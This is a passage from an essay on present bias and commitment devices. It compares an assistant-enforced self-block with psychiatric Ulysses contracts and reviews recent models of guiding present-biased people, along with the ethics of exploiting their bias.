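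She may also have changed her mind about the block itself, without learning anything new about that evening. The assistant can ask whether she wants to lift it for next week too. Present bias gives her no reason to want that, so if she says yes, the assistant has good grounds to treat her answer as a new plan. The assistant should be harder to persuade if she wants the block lifted only for tonight.

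The person can settle much of this conflict when she sets up the block, by listing exceptions, choosing the delay and saying how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the assistant later refuses her request, it is following a procedure she agreed to and doesn't have to claim to know her true self. Someone still has to decide that the earlier agreement outweighs the later request.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

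Psychiatrists and ethicists have argued about the same problem for decades, with much more at stake. A person with bipolar disorder may know from past episodes that she spends her savings, damages her relationships and refuses treatment when manic. While well, she can write an instruction to treat her in the next episode even if she objects. This is called a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive, and Dutch law provides for such directives.

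Supporters say that the directive lets her stay in control of her life across episodes, and that early treatment can prevent a repeat of harm she has suffered before and knows she wants to avoid. Critics reply that doctors would be forcing treatment on someone who is refusing it at that moment. They also worry that relatives or doctors might pressure her to sign, or that she might not foresee what the treatment will be like. Some doubt that her wishes while well are always more authentically hers than her wishes during an episode.

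A common compromise relies on decision-making capacity, which is roughly the ability to understand a choice and weigh the reasons for it. The directive takes effect only when someone qualified judges that she has lost this capacity, and she can withdraw the directive while she has capacity. Following it is then justified because her illness has impaired her judgement, not merely because her preferences have changed. The hardest cases arise early in an episode, when she may pass a test of capacity but already be making the choices she wanted others to prevent.

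An assistant can't use this justification to refuse to release the gym member or the student, because both are competent and understand their choices. The safeguards are a more useful model. A person can say in advance what should trigger the restriction, ask someone other than the assistant's developer to judge disputed cases, and keep the right to cancel when she isn't tempted. The restriction can also be much milder, since a delay or a small fee may be enough.

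### Whose goals the design serves

Recent algorithms for helping present-biased people also depend on a choice of standard, though some leave out the person's own welfare. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) starts from Kleinberg and Oren's graph model of a naive person. It adds a second party, the principal, who wants the person to complete certain critical steps and can delete steps or add new ones. The algorithm looks for the fewest changes that will get the person to complete the critical steps.

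In their example, an engineer called Bob must deploy a document-analysis system. His team lead, Alice, wants him to do a full evaluation. The reward for deployment is 36, which Bob counts as 18 because his $\beta$ is 1/2.

| Route | Effort of each step | Total effort | Effort as it seems at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Partial testing | 10, 8, 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Full evaluation | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 20 |
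| Full evaluation by a new link | 10, 1, 10, 10 | 31 | 20.5 |

Bob would take the shortcut. If Alice only removes it, he switches to partial testing. So she also adds a short link from the first stage of partial testing to the full evaluation. Bob starts out planning to do partial testing. After the first step, finishing partial testing seems to take $8 + \tfrac12 \times 8 = 12$, while the new link followed by the full evaluation seems to take $1 + \tfrac12(10+10) = 11$, so he switches to the full evaluation.

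Belova and colleagues count this as a success, since Alice gets what she wants. By the long-run criterion, Bob's gain has fallen from 14 to 5. At the start, Bob judges that the route he ends up taking is not worth the reward, and he would have quit if he had known he would take it. Alice may have good reasons, since the evaluation makes the system more reliable and the company has to comply with regulations. But she gets Bob to do it by exploiting his present bias, and the algorithm would work equally well for a principal with worse reasons.

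Belova and colleagues prove that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard even for graphs with a treewidth of 2, which are close to being trees. They also give an algorithm that runs in manageable time when the treewidth is small and the routes to the goal have only a few different total costs. They argue that real projects often have a simple enough structure, because people design them in stages.

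*Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) studies goals and rewards instead of routes. In its model, a naive quasi-hyperbolic person has a fixed number of periods to make a certain amount of progress, and gets a reward only if she reaches that goal. Progress gets harder the more of it she makes in one period. Earlier work on such models mostly fixed $\delta$ at 1, but Akagi and Kurashima let it vary and derive a formula for her progress. They show that each $\delta$ has a threshold for $\beta$, below which some combination of goal and reward will make her start and then give up. A lower $\delta$ raises this threshold, though an exponential discounter never gives up midway.

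A two-day version shows how this happens. Suppose $x$ hours of exercise in a day have a disutility of $x^2$, the reward after the second day is 100, $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$. If the goal is 10 hours, she does a third of them on the first day and the rest on the second. If the goal is 12 hours, she does 4 on the first day, because the whole plan seems to have a disutility of $16 + \tfrac12 \times 64 = 48$ and the reward counts as 50. On the second day, the remaining 8 hours have a disutility of 64, but the reward still counts as only 50, so she quits and gets no reward for the 4 hours she has done. In this task, the threshold for $\beta$ is about 0.62 if $\delta$ is 1 and 0.66 if $\delta$ is 0.8.

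A designer who cares only about total progress may deliberately set an unreachable goal. In this example, doing so doesn't help, because the reachable goal produces more exercise. But Akagi and Kurashima show that in longer tasks an unreachable goal can produce more progress than any goal she would reach, especially when $\beta$ is low and $\delta$ is high. They call such rewards exploitative. They warn that repeated failure can damage people's confidence and their trust in the designer, and that the most present-biased people may lose the most. They therefore also solve the problem using only reachable goals. This protects her from working for a reward she can never get, but the designer is still maximising her progress, not her welfare.

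Akagi and Kurashima also give a fast method for splitting one large reward into several smaller ones with nearer deadlines. The best interval between rewards changes greatly with $\delta$, even within the range that field studies usually find, roughly 0.90 to 0.99. This makes the advice hard to use, since Abbring and colleagues could hardly separate $\beta$ from $\delta$ even with a million simulated people. The advice also depends on the form of the discount function. In a related continuous-time model with hyperbolic discounting, unreachable goals never increase progress, and it is always best to split the reward finely. Akagi and Kurashima are unsure why the two models give different results, and call for experiments to test which describes people better.

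Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, takes a person's stated goal as the standard. If someone skips her exercises, the assistant treats her as too short-sighted to reach that goal and tries to make her more patient, as the physiotherapy app of Moore and colleagues does. Because its model of the person is simple, the assistant can adapt to someone new after few interactions, and in simulations it reached nearly the best possible performance faster than the alternatives. The stated goal usually comes from the planning self, so the assistant favors that self's wishes before it collects any data. In 2025, Nofshin was still running a study with language learners to find out whether the approach changes what people do.
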